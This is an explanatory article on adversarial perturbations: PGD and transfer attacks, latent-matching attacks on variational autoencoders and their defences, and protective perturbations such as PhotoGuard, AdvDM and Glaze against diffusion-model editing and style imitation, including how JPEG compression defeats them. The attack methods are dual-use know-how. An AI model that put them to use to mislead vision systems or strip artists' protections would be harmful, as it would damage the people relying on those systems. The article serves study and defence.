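# Adversarial attacks on generative models and on CAPTCHA-style tests of humanity

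## What adversarial perturbations, generative models and CAPTCHAs are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, a sound or some other input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err while a person notices little or nothing. The usual example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees the same panda in the altered picture, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2 per cent confidence, so the pattern was not simply a hidden picture of a gibbon.

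CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They also depend on a gap between human and machine perception, since people must be able to solve them but programs must not. The two subjects overlap because some designers now add perturbations to their puzzles, and the programs used to solve them are increasingly the kinds of vision model that perturbations mislead.

### The formal problem

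Write an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour in each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives it. The task is to find a list of changes δ such that

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any one value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any value may change. Image files normally record brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each number rise or fall by at most 4.

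An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and needs f(x + δ) = t. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that an untargeted attack is a targeted one with a set of acceptable targets, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the problem the other way round, fixing the target label and searching for the smallest δ that produced it. They could make AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a varied set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

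The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the set of allowed changes to capture similarity as people see it, but left better measures of that similarity to future research. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations computed against several models at once sometimes look meaningful to people, and presents this as a clue that an image built to fool machines might also influence people.

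### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the size of the effect with a simple linear model. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. It might then label an image "panda" if the total is high and "not a panda" if it is low.

Take a picture 224 pixels square with three colours, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. Now raise every input that has a positive weight by 4/255, and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these moves pushes the total up by about 0.00016 on average, which is nothing. But there are 150,528 of them, and they all push the same way:

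150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

A logistic classifier converts the total into a probability. A shift of 23.6 raises a total of −10 to 13.6, which raises the probability from about 0.005 per cent to more than 99.999 per cent, though no pixel has changed visibly.

Random noise of the same strength does very little. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the effects mostly cancel. With every weight 0.01 in size, the typical shift is about 0.06, nearly 400 times smaller than when the directions are chosen deliberately. The choice of direction therefore matters far more than the amount of change, and it matters more as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues used chosen directions against a logistic classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. They allowed a large change of 0.25 per pixel, but the digits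 are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them after a change of that size.

Researchers dispute whether the same account holds for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because the components of these networks are nearly linear over much of their range. If so, a picture and its perturbed version should lie in the same linear region, a part of input space where the network's output follows a single linear formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. The linear example still shows that tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it is not a settled explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

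### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no single list of weights to take the signs from, so the signs come from the gradient instead. For each input number, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's error, or "loss", would rise if that number increased slightly. Software computes the gradient with the same backward calculation used in training.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, moving every value up or down by the full ε according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead.

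1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises.

In symbols, with y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the pull-back, each round computes

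xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))].

A targeted version takes steps that reduce the loss for the chosen label t. Small steps help because a gradient is reliable only near the point where it was computed, and PGD recomputes it after every step.

The loss has many separate peaks as the image varies, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no method relying on gradients alone would find much more damaging perturbations, though they acknowledged that their search could not exclude a rare, isolated one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

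### Access, surrogates and transfer

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's internals, so a basic fact about any experiment is how much of the model the perturber can access. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines white-box access as unrestricted, meaning the perturber knows the model's parameters, its training data and anything else useful. Under black-box access, the perturber sees only outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two, as when a company keeps its product private but has built it around a publicly available image encoder.

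An attacker without white-box access to the target model can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model they can access, and then try it on the target. If the perturbation also works on the target, it transfers.

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among small classifiers of handwritten digits. They computed perturbations that fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units every time. A similar network with 200-unit layers misclassified only 6.6 per cent of the same perturbed images. Perturbations computed against the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time. These rates are low but not due to chance, because random noise stronger than either set of perturbations caused no errors in either network. Perturbations from one heavily constrained linear classifier transferred much more often, fooling the other models between 34 and 76 per cent of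 the time, though they were more than twice as large.

The attacker's level of access also affects how well a defence works. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for small colour photographs on perturbed examples to make it resistant. Its accuracy was 64 per cent against black-box and transferred perturbations, but 46 per cent against white-box PGD. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had.

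A perturbation may also have to survive changes to the picture before it reaches the model. Websites compress and resize pictures, and cameras blur them. Some perturbations survive surprisingly large changes. In an example from OpenAI, someone printed a perturbed picture of a washer on ordinary paper and photographed it with a smartphone, and a classifier still labelled it a "safe".

### Three kinds of generative model

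A generative model produces images, sound or text rather than only a label. Almost any change to the input will alter some detail of the output, so the condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) from the definition above does not by itself identify a failure. Researchers instead measure how far the output is from what it should have been, or how close it is to an output the perturber wanted.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a latent code, a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from that code. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and the model uses these to draw the number at random. Training makes the rebuilt pictures resemble the originals. It also keeps the codes of all pictures close to one common bell curve, so that the decoder can turn a fresh draw from the curve into a new picture. If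 a perturbation to the encoder's input shifts the code far enough, the decoder produces the wrong picture even though it is working normally.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text description. At each step, it subtracts the noise predicted by a network, which developers train by adding noise to pictures and having it predict what they added. An image perturbation can affect this process only when a user supplies a picture, either to edit or as a sample of a face or style to imitate. Many diffusion systems first compress that picture with a VAE's encoder and remove noise from the latent code rather than from the pixels. A perturbation can then act on the encoder or on the noise-predicting network, and if someone trains the model further on the perturbed pictures, it can distort what the model learns from them.

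A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, another component converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. A perturbation of the pixels changes the encoder's output and so affects every later step. Besides giving a wrong label, the model can describe an object that is not there or misdescribe the whole scene.

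### What a CAPTCHA is

A CAPTCHA is an automatically generated and graded test that people should pass and programs should fail. The letters stand for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Turing's original test a human judge tries to spot the machine; here a machine does the judging. Familiar versions ask a visitor to type a string of warped letters, to pick out the photographs that contain a traffic light, or to write down spoken digits from a noisy recording. (The inventors' formal definition, from 2003, is stricter and ties the test to an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence.)

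Sites use CAPTCHAs to guard actions that are harmless once but damaging when a program repeats them thousands of times. Examples include opening an email account, posting a comment and copying a page. A program that tries to pass the test is called a solver. The designer has to keep the share of people who pass well above the share of solver attempts that succeed, but making the puzzle harder tends to lower both.

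Changes that make an image harder for people to read can trouble a program less, as Szegedy and colleagues found in experiments with digits. When they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got about half of them right. Computed perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong left the digits easy to read but reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. A digit classifier is not a CAPTCHA solver, but the result suggests why designers might add computed perturbations to a puzzle rather than more visible clutter. A puzzle with such perturbations is called an adversarial CAPTCHA.

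### Three meanings of "attack"

Writers on these subjects use the word "attack" for three activities, and the victim is different in each.

In the security literature, an attack usually means perturbing an input so that a model makes an error that harms the people who rely on it. If such an attack caused a car's vision system to misread a road sign, the driver would be the victim.

But an artist can also perturb her own painting before she posts it, so that an image generator cannot copy her style. The mathematics is the same, but the person adding the perturbation is now the defender. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey this use in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, and they therefore call the owner of the picture the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted model the "adversary". In their template, the altered picture must stay within a small distance ε of the original, so that people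 can still enjoy it, and the unwanted model must fail on it even after the adversary has compressed, restored or otherwise processed it.

White-box access makes for the more informative test in research on attacks because it shows the worst that can happen. But someone protecting a picture can seldom inspect the service that will process it, so only black-box results matter much to her. Zhang and colleagues stress that she also cannot change the perturbation after releasing the picture, while the adversary has the picture and unlimited attempts.

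Solving a CAPTCHA is an attack in another sense, because the solver is trying to get past a barrier. The solver usually leaves the puzzle unchanged and tries to answer it correctly, rather than trying to make a model err. In an adversarial CAPTCHA, the site adds a perturbation and the attacker wants to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues place protective perturbations and adversarial CAPTCHAs in one family, although separate research communities developed them. They argue that both work because gradient-based training leaves a model dependent on faint statistical features of its input that human perception discards. They call this dependence structural, note that a decade of new architectures has not removed it, and expect this kind of protection to last as long as developers build models this way. The record since 2013 supports the claim that the weakness persists, but the claim that protection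 will last needs more evidence. Every new model may have some such weakness, but not necessarily the same one, and a perturbation fixed on the day its owner posted a picture has to work on models built later. The survey also finds that most protections have been tested only against opponents who did not adapt, or adapted weakly.

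## Altered inputs that mislead a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder can compress pictures for sending. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes to get the picture back. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) uses this arrangement to explain why anyone would attack a generative model. In its scenario, the attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender decides to share it. The kitten looks normal, but the picture contains a perturbation that makes the encoder produce the wrong code. The receiver's decoder then reconstructs a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

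The attacker needs a copy of the shared VAE, which amounts to white-box access, and a way to get the sender to pick the altered picture. They do not tamper with the transmission. The sender and receiver can also be the same party at different times. If a surveillance system compressed its video this way before analysing it, it could end up analysing footage the attacker chose.

Kos and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, not a working compression product. They used three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs) and CelebA (more than 200,000 celebrity faces, which they shrank to 64 pixels square). Most of their results concern the VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that tries to tell real pictures from generated ones. They preferred it because its reconstructions were better.

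### Three ways to choose the perturbation

Write E for the encoder, D for the decoder, x for the original picture and x* for the altered one. Each attack searches for the x* that minimises

λ · ‖x* − x‖ + loss(x*).

The distance ‖x* − x‖ penalises visible change, the loss measures how far the attack is from its goal, and λ sets the balance between them. PGD keeps the change within a fixed limit, whereas this search can make a change of any size if it lowers the loss enough to offset the added distance penalty. The three attacks differ only in the loss they use.

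The classifier attack reduces the task to the familiar problem of fooling a classifier. The attacker freezes the VAE, trains an ordinary classifier to predict labels from latent codes, and looks for an input x* whose code the classifier gives the target label. On normal MNIST digits, the classifier was 98.05 per cent accurate.

In the VAE-loss attack, the attacker looks for an altered input x* whose reconstruction resembles that of a target picture xₜ. The attacker computes the target's reconstruction, D(E(xₜ)). The VAE's training loss includes a comparison between a picture and its reconstruction. The attacker replaces this with a comparison between D(E(x*)) and D(E(xₜ)) and keeps the rest of the loss unchanged. The attack is slow because every step of the search runs the decoder as well as the encoder.

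The latent attack minimises ‖E(x*) − E(xₜ)‖, the distance between the codes of the altered input x* and the target xₜ, without using the decoder. If the codes match, the decoder produces the same picture from both.

### A latent code with one number

Suppose that the code is a single number and the encoder is linear. A perturbation δ then moves the code by w·δ, where w lists the code's sensitivity to each pixel. Let Δ be the gap between the original code and the target code. With squared distances, which keep the algebra simple, the latent attack minimises

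λ‖δ‖² + (w·δ − Δ)².

Only the part of δ that points along w moves the code. Any other part adds cost for nothing, so the best δ points along w. Call its length s. With ‖w‖ = 10 and Δ = 2, the expression becomes λs² + (10s − 2)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

s = 20 / (λ + 100).

If λ = 100, then s = 0.1 and the code moves by 1, half the gap. The sum being minimized is then 2, with 1 from the change to the picture and 1 from the remaining gap. It would be 4 if the picture were left unchanged or if the gap were closed completely. As λ approaches 0, s approaches 0.2 and the code reaches the target. A change of length 0.2, spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, is typically about 0.007 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

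In this example, every extra 0.01 of perturbation length closes another 0.1 of the gap until none is left. The length needed to close the gap is Δ/‖w‖, so a steeper encoder is easier to mislead. Real encoders are not linear, and an attack must change many of their outputs at once. On MNIST, the latent attack by Kos and colleagues found perturbations with an average length of 2.96, about 15 times the length in the example.

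### Which attacks worked

Kos and colleagues scored thousands of attempts automatically. They ran each altered picture through the VAE, fed the reconstruction back into the encoder, and had the attached classifier label the result. One score counts every attempt whose reconstruction no longer had the original label, and a stricter one counts only those whose reconstruction got the target label. For house numbers, they also looked at the reconstructions themselves. The pixel changes below are root-mean-square averages, and the last column covers attempts to turn other digits into a 0.

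| Attack | Pixel change, MNIST | Pixel change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST images | Outcome on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.120 | 0.032 | 277 | No effective setting found |
| VAE loss | 0.131 | 0.043 | 734 | About 5 in 100 could pass for a 0 |
| Latent | 0.105 | 0.051 | 236 | About 85 in 100 were convincing |

The classifier attack almost always fooled the attached classifier on MNIST, but many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit. When the target was 4, no reconstruction scored as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which confidently labels some codes that are unlike anything in the training data. The decoder cannot turn such a code into a plausible digit. In those cases the attack exploits a weakness in the classifier rather than in the VAE.

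On MNIST, the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack did about equally well. On SVHN, the latent attack did far better, with 85 against 5. It also changed the pixels more, but the difference in distortion is probably too small to explain that gap. On CelebA, the VAE-loss attack produced better likenesses of the target face with slightly less change to the input. Kos and colleagues still conclude that the latent attack was consistently the best, which the MNIST and SVHN results support better than the CelebA results do.

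Several variants of the attack failed. A single fast-gradient step on the VAE loss changed the digit in two of 100 VAE-GAN reconstructions and in none from the plain VAE. An untargeted latent attack, which only pushed the code away from its original position, usually produced no usable image because nothing limited how far the code could move. Random noise as strong as the computed perturbations did not significantly change the reconstructions, so the direction of the change mattered here too.

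The counts also overstate some of the successes. Kos and colleagues showed 12 altered house numbers, 11 of which the VAE-GAN reconstructed as a 0. But two of the altered inputs already looked like a 0, and two more could pass for either a 0 or the original digit. The changes are also large compared with those in classifier attacks. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the latent attack's 0.105 on MNIST is a typical change of about 27 steps out of 255.

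### Why success is hard to define

In December 2016, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle published a latent-matching attack in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. Kos and colleagues describe this work as concurrent with their own. Tabacof and colleagues measured the distance between codes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, because a VAE's encoder gives distributions rather than fixed numbers.

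They came to a less alarming conclusion. Distortions of the size that misleads classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and getting a reconstruction very close to the target required heavy distortion. By tuning the penalty by hand, they could find intermediate cases, where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

Whether such a case is a success is a matter of judgement, because a reconstruction can be blurred or halfway between two digits, whereas a classifier's label either changes or does not. Tabacof and colleagues therefore tested 25 pairs of original and target pictures at 100 penalty settings each, and plotted the distortion of the input against the distance between the output and the target. The plots were nearly straight lines until the codes matched, and flat after that, as in the one-number example.

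They then asked whether classifiers are really different. As the distortion grows, the probability a classifier outputs changes suddenly, but the raw score used to compute that probability changes in proportion to the distortion, like the autoencoder's output. The sudden change therefore comes from converting scores to probabilities. It still matters to anyone who acts on the label, but the claim that autoencoders are more robust than classifiers partly reflects how the two models' outputs are expressed.

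The two groups disagree about how well it works to target the output directly. Tabacof and colleagues only blurred the reconstruction when they tried it. Kos and colleagues thought this attack resembled their own VAE-loss attack, which they call very successful. On SVHN, however, their attack rarely reached the target, which is closer to what Tabacof and colleagues saw.

Kuzina and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed reporting several measures together. One is how far the attack moved the code. The others use a similarity index, modelled on human perception, that compares two pictures at several scales. A successful attack keeps the altered picture similar to the original while making their reconstructions dissimilar. If the attacker had a target picture, the altered picture's reconstruction should also resemble the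 target's. No threshold on these measures defines success, but they distinguish a subtle attack from one that simply replaced the picture.

### Large changes that leave the output the same

In a "Type I" attack, the attacker changes the input a great deal but the model's output stays the same. The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. Here, the model still accepts an image as a "1" after the attacker has turned it into something else. An ordinary perturbation causes a false negative, or Type II error, because it makes the model reject a genuine "1". Tang, Huang and colleagues introduced Type I attacks on classifiers in *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) and reported that many defences against small perturbations did not stop them.

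Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, applied it to VAEs. They looked for an input x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖ > ε and G(x′) ≈ G(x),

where G is the whole VAE and ε is now a minimum change instead of a maximum. Their search pushes the input away from the original picture while holding the reconstruction in place. On MNIST, the altered inputs differed from the originals by a root-mean-square 0.611 on the 0-to-1 scale, which left meaningless noise, but the two reconstructions differed by only 0.059. That is less than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error on MNIST, 0.099. On CelebA the inputs differed by 0.308 and the reconstructions by 0.029, and two face-recognition systems matched the reconstructions as the same person.

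Some of this is unavoidable because a code with fewer numbers than the picture has pixels cannot record every difference between pictures. Some different pictures must therefore have nearly the same code. The danger is narrower than in the kitten scenario, because a person would notice that the input was noise. It matters most when nobody looks at the input and a later program receives only the reconstruction or the code.

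### Defences

Kos and colleagues left defences to future work. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) took up the problem in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. They argued that a VAE is vulnerable only if small changes to the picture cause large changes in the code, and small changes in the code cause large changes in the output. A VAE with almost no randomness in its codes can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes belong to unrelated pictures. If training makes the codes noisier, so that the codes of similar pictures overlap, neighbouring codes have to decode to similar pictures.

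Existing training penalties, designed to produce codes that people could interpret, can also make VAEs harder to attack. The β-VAE multiplies the usual pressure towards the common bell curve by a factor β. The β-TCVAE penalises statistical dependence between the numbers in the code, which reduces reconstruction quality less. Willetts and colleagues ran latent attacks on β-TCVAEs and found that the attacker ended further from the target as β rose above 1, although in many cases the benefit shrank again when β was too large. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues also concluded in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) that such penalties can help.

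Reconstruction quality still suffered, so Willetts and colleagues combined the penalty with a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent code, and named the result the Seatbelt-VAE. They illustrated the difference with an attack that tried to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into the editor Anna Wintour. The standard VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour, the β-TCVAE's looked like neither of them, and the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The penalty brought no such improvement in a simpler hierarchy, where the picture depended directly only on the lowest layer of the code. Willetts and colleagues suspect that an attacker had to manipulate only that layer.

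Kuzina and colleagues' 2021 experiments weaken the case for relying on β alone. On pictures of clothing, a higher β kept the attacked code closer to the original code, but the reconstruction was still closer to the target than to the original, and the attacker did not need a more visible perturbation. Measuring only the movement of the code would have suggested an improvement. The researchers also misled NVAE, a large hierarchical model that generates realistic faces, by matching only the upper layers of its code. NVAE lacks the Seatbelt-VAE's penalty, so this result is evidence against using hierarchy alone, not against combining it with the penalty.

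Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, instead repair the code after the attack. The altered kitten still looks like a kitten, so a code that decodes to a bank request is an unlikely explanation of the picture. Their defence starts at the suspect code and uses a sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to take a series of partly random steps towards codes that explain the picture better. It needs no retraining, and they report that it beat the earlier defences by a significant margin. But they assume that the attacker has no access to the added step, so the defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it.

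Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argued in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that the usual attacks had been too weak to reveal how vulnerable autoencoders are. Some layers shrink their inputs almost to zero along certain directions, so the gradient fades as it passes back through them. The search for a damaging perturbation then stalls, and the model looks robust even though such a perturbation exists.

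Their remedy is to maximise a product,

(distortion of the output) × (sum of the distortions at the intermediate layers).

By the product rule, the gradient of this expression includes the intermediate layers' gradients multiplied by the output distortion. If the gradient from the output fades, those from earlier layers can still guide the search. The new attack distorted the output of NVAE, which has many such shrinking layers, 38 to 57 per cent more than the older attacks did. It performed about as well as they did against a β-VAE, which has milder shrinkage.

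When the Monte Carlo repair was switched on and the attacker's calculation included it, the new attack's advantage over the strongest older attack rose to as much as 102 per cent for NVAE and 78 per cent for the β-VAE. Overall distortion was still lower than without the repair, so the defence helps even against an attacker who knows about it. However, tests with the older attacks made it look stronger than it is.

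### The autoencoders inside image generators

The early experiments used small pictures and small models, but the same weakness matters in diffusion systems such as Stable Diffusion, where the VAE's encoder appears to be the easiest part to attack. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small-scale experiments in which PGD became much less effective when it perturbed the latent code directly and so could not exploit the encoder's gradients. *CAT* (2025) likewise attributes the effect of perturbed pictures on these systems to distorted latent codes and proposes retraining the autoencoder to reconstruct such pictures correctly.

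In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE. At each training step they used PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to find a perturbation that spoiled the reconstruction, then adjusted the encoder so that the perturbed picture decoded to the clean one. A penalty kept the codes of unperturbed pictures close to their old values, because the diffusion network had learned to work with those values. They trained the encoder for 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures.

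Most measures of reconstruction quality improved slightly after retraining, although making a model more robust normally makes it less accurate. One perceptual measure got slightly worse. To test robustness, Lee and colleagues had the generator edit 100 pictures with and without perturbations from three existing tools, and measured the difference between the two sets of edits with the Fréchet inception distance, where lower means more alike. Retraining reduced the distance from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. The distance is a rough measure with so few pictures, and perturbations computed afresh against the retrained encoder would be a harder test. PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze are meant to protect pictures from unwanted editing or imitation, so an encoder that resists them removes that protection.

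## Altered pictures meant to stop diffusion models from copying or editing them

An owner who wants to keep diffusion models from using her picture can compute a perturbation with a public model such as Stable Diffusion and upload only the altered copy.

Picture owners worry about two kinds of misuse. In editing, someone gives a trained model a single photograph and describes the change they want. In style imitation, someone collects an artist's pictures and fine-tunes a model on them (trains it further) until it can produce any subject in the artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that an imitator needed as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

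### PhotoGuard and the editing of single pictures

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues built PhotoGuard to hinder editing, and describe it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). In their main example, Stable Diffusion turns a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. They accept that nobody can prevent such forgeries altogether, since a skilled Photoshop user could always make them. PhotoGuard is meant to make forgery difficult again now that diffusion models have removed the need for skill.

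PhotoGuard has two versions. The simpler one, the encoder attack, uses PGD to find the perturbation δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E is the generator's encoder and z is the latent code of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. This is the latent-code matching that misled variational autoencoders, except that the owner of the picture now does it. With a budget of 16/255, the generator starts from a code close to that of the grey square and has little of the original photograph to work with.

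It still has the written request, however. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding, the edited picture still showed two men in wedding suits, though with flaws that gave the forgery away. The second version, the diffusion attack, therefore targets the finished edit. It minimises

‖f(x + δ) − y‖²,

where f is the whole editing process and y is the picture that the owner wants it to produce, again perhaps a grey square. The wedding suits then disappeared too. This version costs much more to compute, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The full calculation did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so the researchers ran it through only a few of the steps.

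Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected and unprotected pictures. They found a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected picture, then reused it on the protected copy so that any difference came from the perturbation. The Fréchet inception distance between the two sets of edits was 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the diffusion attack, compared with 83 for random noise of the same strength. A structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical pictures, was 0.75 for random noise, 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack.

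These figures show that the perturbation changed the edits, but not how often an edit would still have fooled someone. The test also favored the owner, who computed the perturbation on the same version of Stable Diffusion that the forger used. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that users can reach most of the strongest editing models only through an online interface, so an owner cannot compute gradients on them.

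Ordinary handling of a picture can also undo the protection. Two months after PhotoGuard appeared, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that JPEG compression made protected pictures editable again, with the original subject intact. Websites often compress uploads, so a forger might not have to do anything to remove the protection. Allowing larger changes to the picture helps the perturbation survive compression, but *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that this also leaves visible noise.

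### AdvDM and the denoising loss

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues designed in 2023 to hinder the imitation of paintings, works on the network N that predicts noise. If n is the noise that developers add to a latent code in training, and zₜ is the noisy code at a randomly chosen step t, the network's loss is

‖n − N(zₜ, t)‖²,

averaged over many draws of n and t. Training changes the network to lower this loss. AdvDM leaves the network alone and changes the picture to raise it.

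If the true noise for one number in the code is 0.5 and the network predicts 0.4, the squared error is 0.01. If a perturbation of the picture shifts the prediction to 0.1, the error rises to 0.16. The owner cannot know which noise an imitator's software will draw, so AdvDM keeps drawing new noise as it searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on average.

AdvDM seeks any change that makes a picture hard for the network to denoise and, unlike PhotoGuard, needs no target picture. A model fine-tuned on such pictures should then learn features of the perturbation instead of the artist's style. Anti-DreamBooth, a tool meant to prevent fake pictures of particular people, also maximises the prediction error. According to *DCT-Shield*, Mist combines an attack on the encoder with one on the noise prediction and steers both with a chosen target image.

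### Glaze and the choice of a false style

Shan and colleagues argued that general-purpose perturbations protect artists inefficiently because much of the change goes to features other than style. The encoder also records the objects in a painting, their positions and their colours, and it does no harm if an imitator's model learns that the artist paints castles. Suppose that the encoder's output has 100 features, 10 of which describe style, and that a perturbation can move the output a total distance of 1. If it moves every feature equally, each moves by 0.1 and the style part moves by only √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32. If it moves only the style features, the style part moves the full distance of 1.

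Real encoders do not keep style in a separate set of features, and nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Glaze avoids both problems by using a generative model to repaint the picture.

1. It chooses a target style that differs from the artist's own, picking at random among candidates at a moderately large distance. In the experiments, the researchers drew on 1,119 styles.
2. It produces a copy of the picture in that style, with the same subject and composition. An impressionist landscape might become a cubist version of the same landscape.
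3. It searches for a small perturbation of the original that brings its features close to those of the repainted copy.

The original and the copy have nearly the same content, so most of the difference between their features comes from style. In symbols, with Φ for the feature extractor and x′ for the repainted copy, Glaze minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the visible change exceeds the budget p, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.05. Each picture took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

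If an imitator fine-tunes a model on the altered pictures, the model should link the artist's name to a mixture of her style and the false one. The researchers expected even a partial shift to help, because a generator's output varies continuously with what it has learned. A face-recognition system may still give the right name after a small shift in its features, whereas a partial shift in a generator can put thick oil brushstrokes in the middle of a realistic portrait and spoil the copy.

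### How artists judged Glaze

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 professional artists, and a smaller group of 151 answered a second survey with harder tests. The researchers made imitations of work by four living artists, who supplied unpublished pictures, and nine historical painters. Each participant saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

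| What the imitator had or did | Artists rating the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Unprotected pictures | 4–5% |
| Protected pictures | 93–94% |
| Protected pictures, uploaded to a commercial imitation service | 92–93% |
| A different feature extractor from the artist's | More than 90% |
| Three unprotected pictures for every protected one | 87% |
| Compression or added noise before fine-tuning | More than 87% |
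| The same, followed by repair of the finished imitations | More than 85% |

The commercial service is the most realistic of these tests, since the researchers did not know which model or method it used. The result for mixed collections matters for established artists because their older pictures are already in circulation. More than 92 per cent of participants were willing to post pictures with the visible changes made at the chosen budget, and nearly a third would have accepted a budget four times as large, which made the changes obvious to anyone.

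The measure of success covers more than style, however, because participants also counted the protection as successful when an imitation was a bad picture. When DALL·E-mega, a weaker open-source generator, imitated unprotected work, participants still rated the protection successful about 30 per cent of the time, although there was none. A ruined imitation protects the artist as well as one in the wrong style, provided that the imitator cannot repair or avoid the damage. Shan and colleagues tried several countermeasures, and their repairs did not rescue the imitations, but this result depends on how good their attempts were.

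### Nightshade and poisoned training data

Nightshade, the Glaze researchers' next tool, is meant to damage a model that a developer trains on pictures taken without permission. PhotoGuard, by contrast, is meant to spoil edits of the perturbed picture itself, and Glaze is meant to spoil the imitation of one artist.

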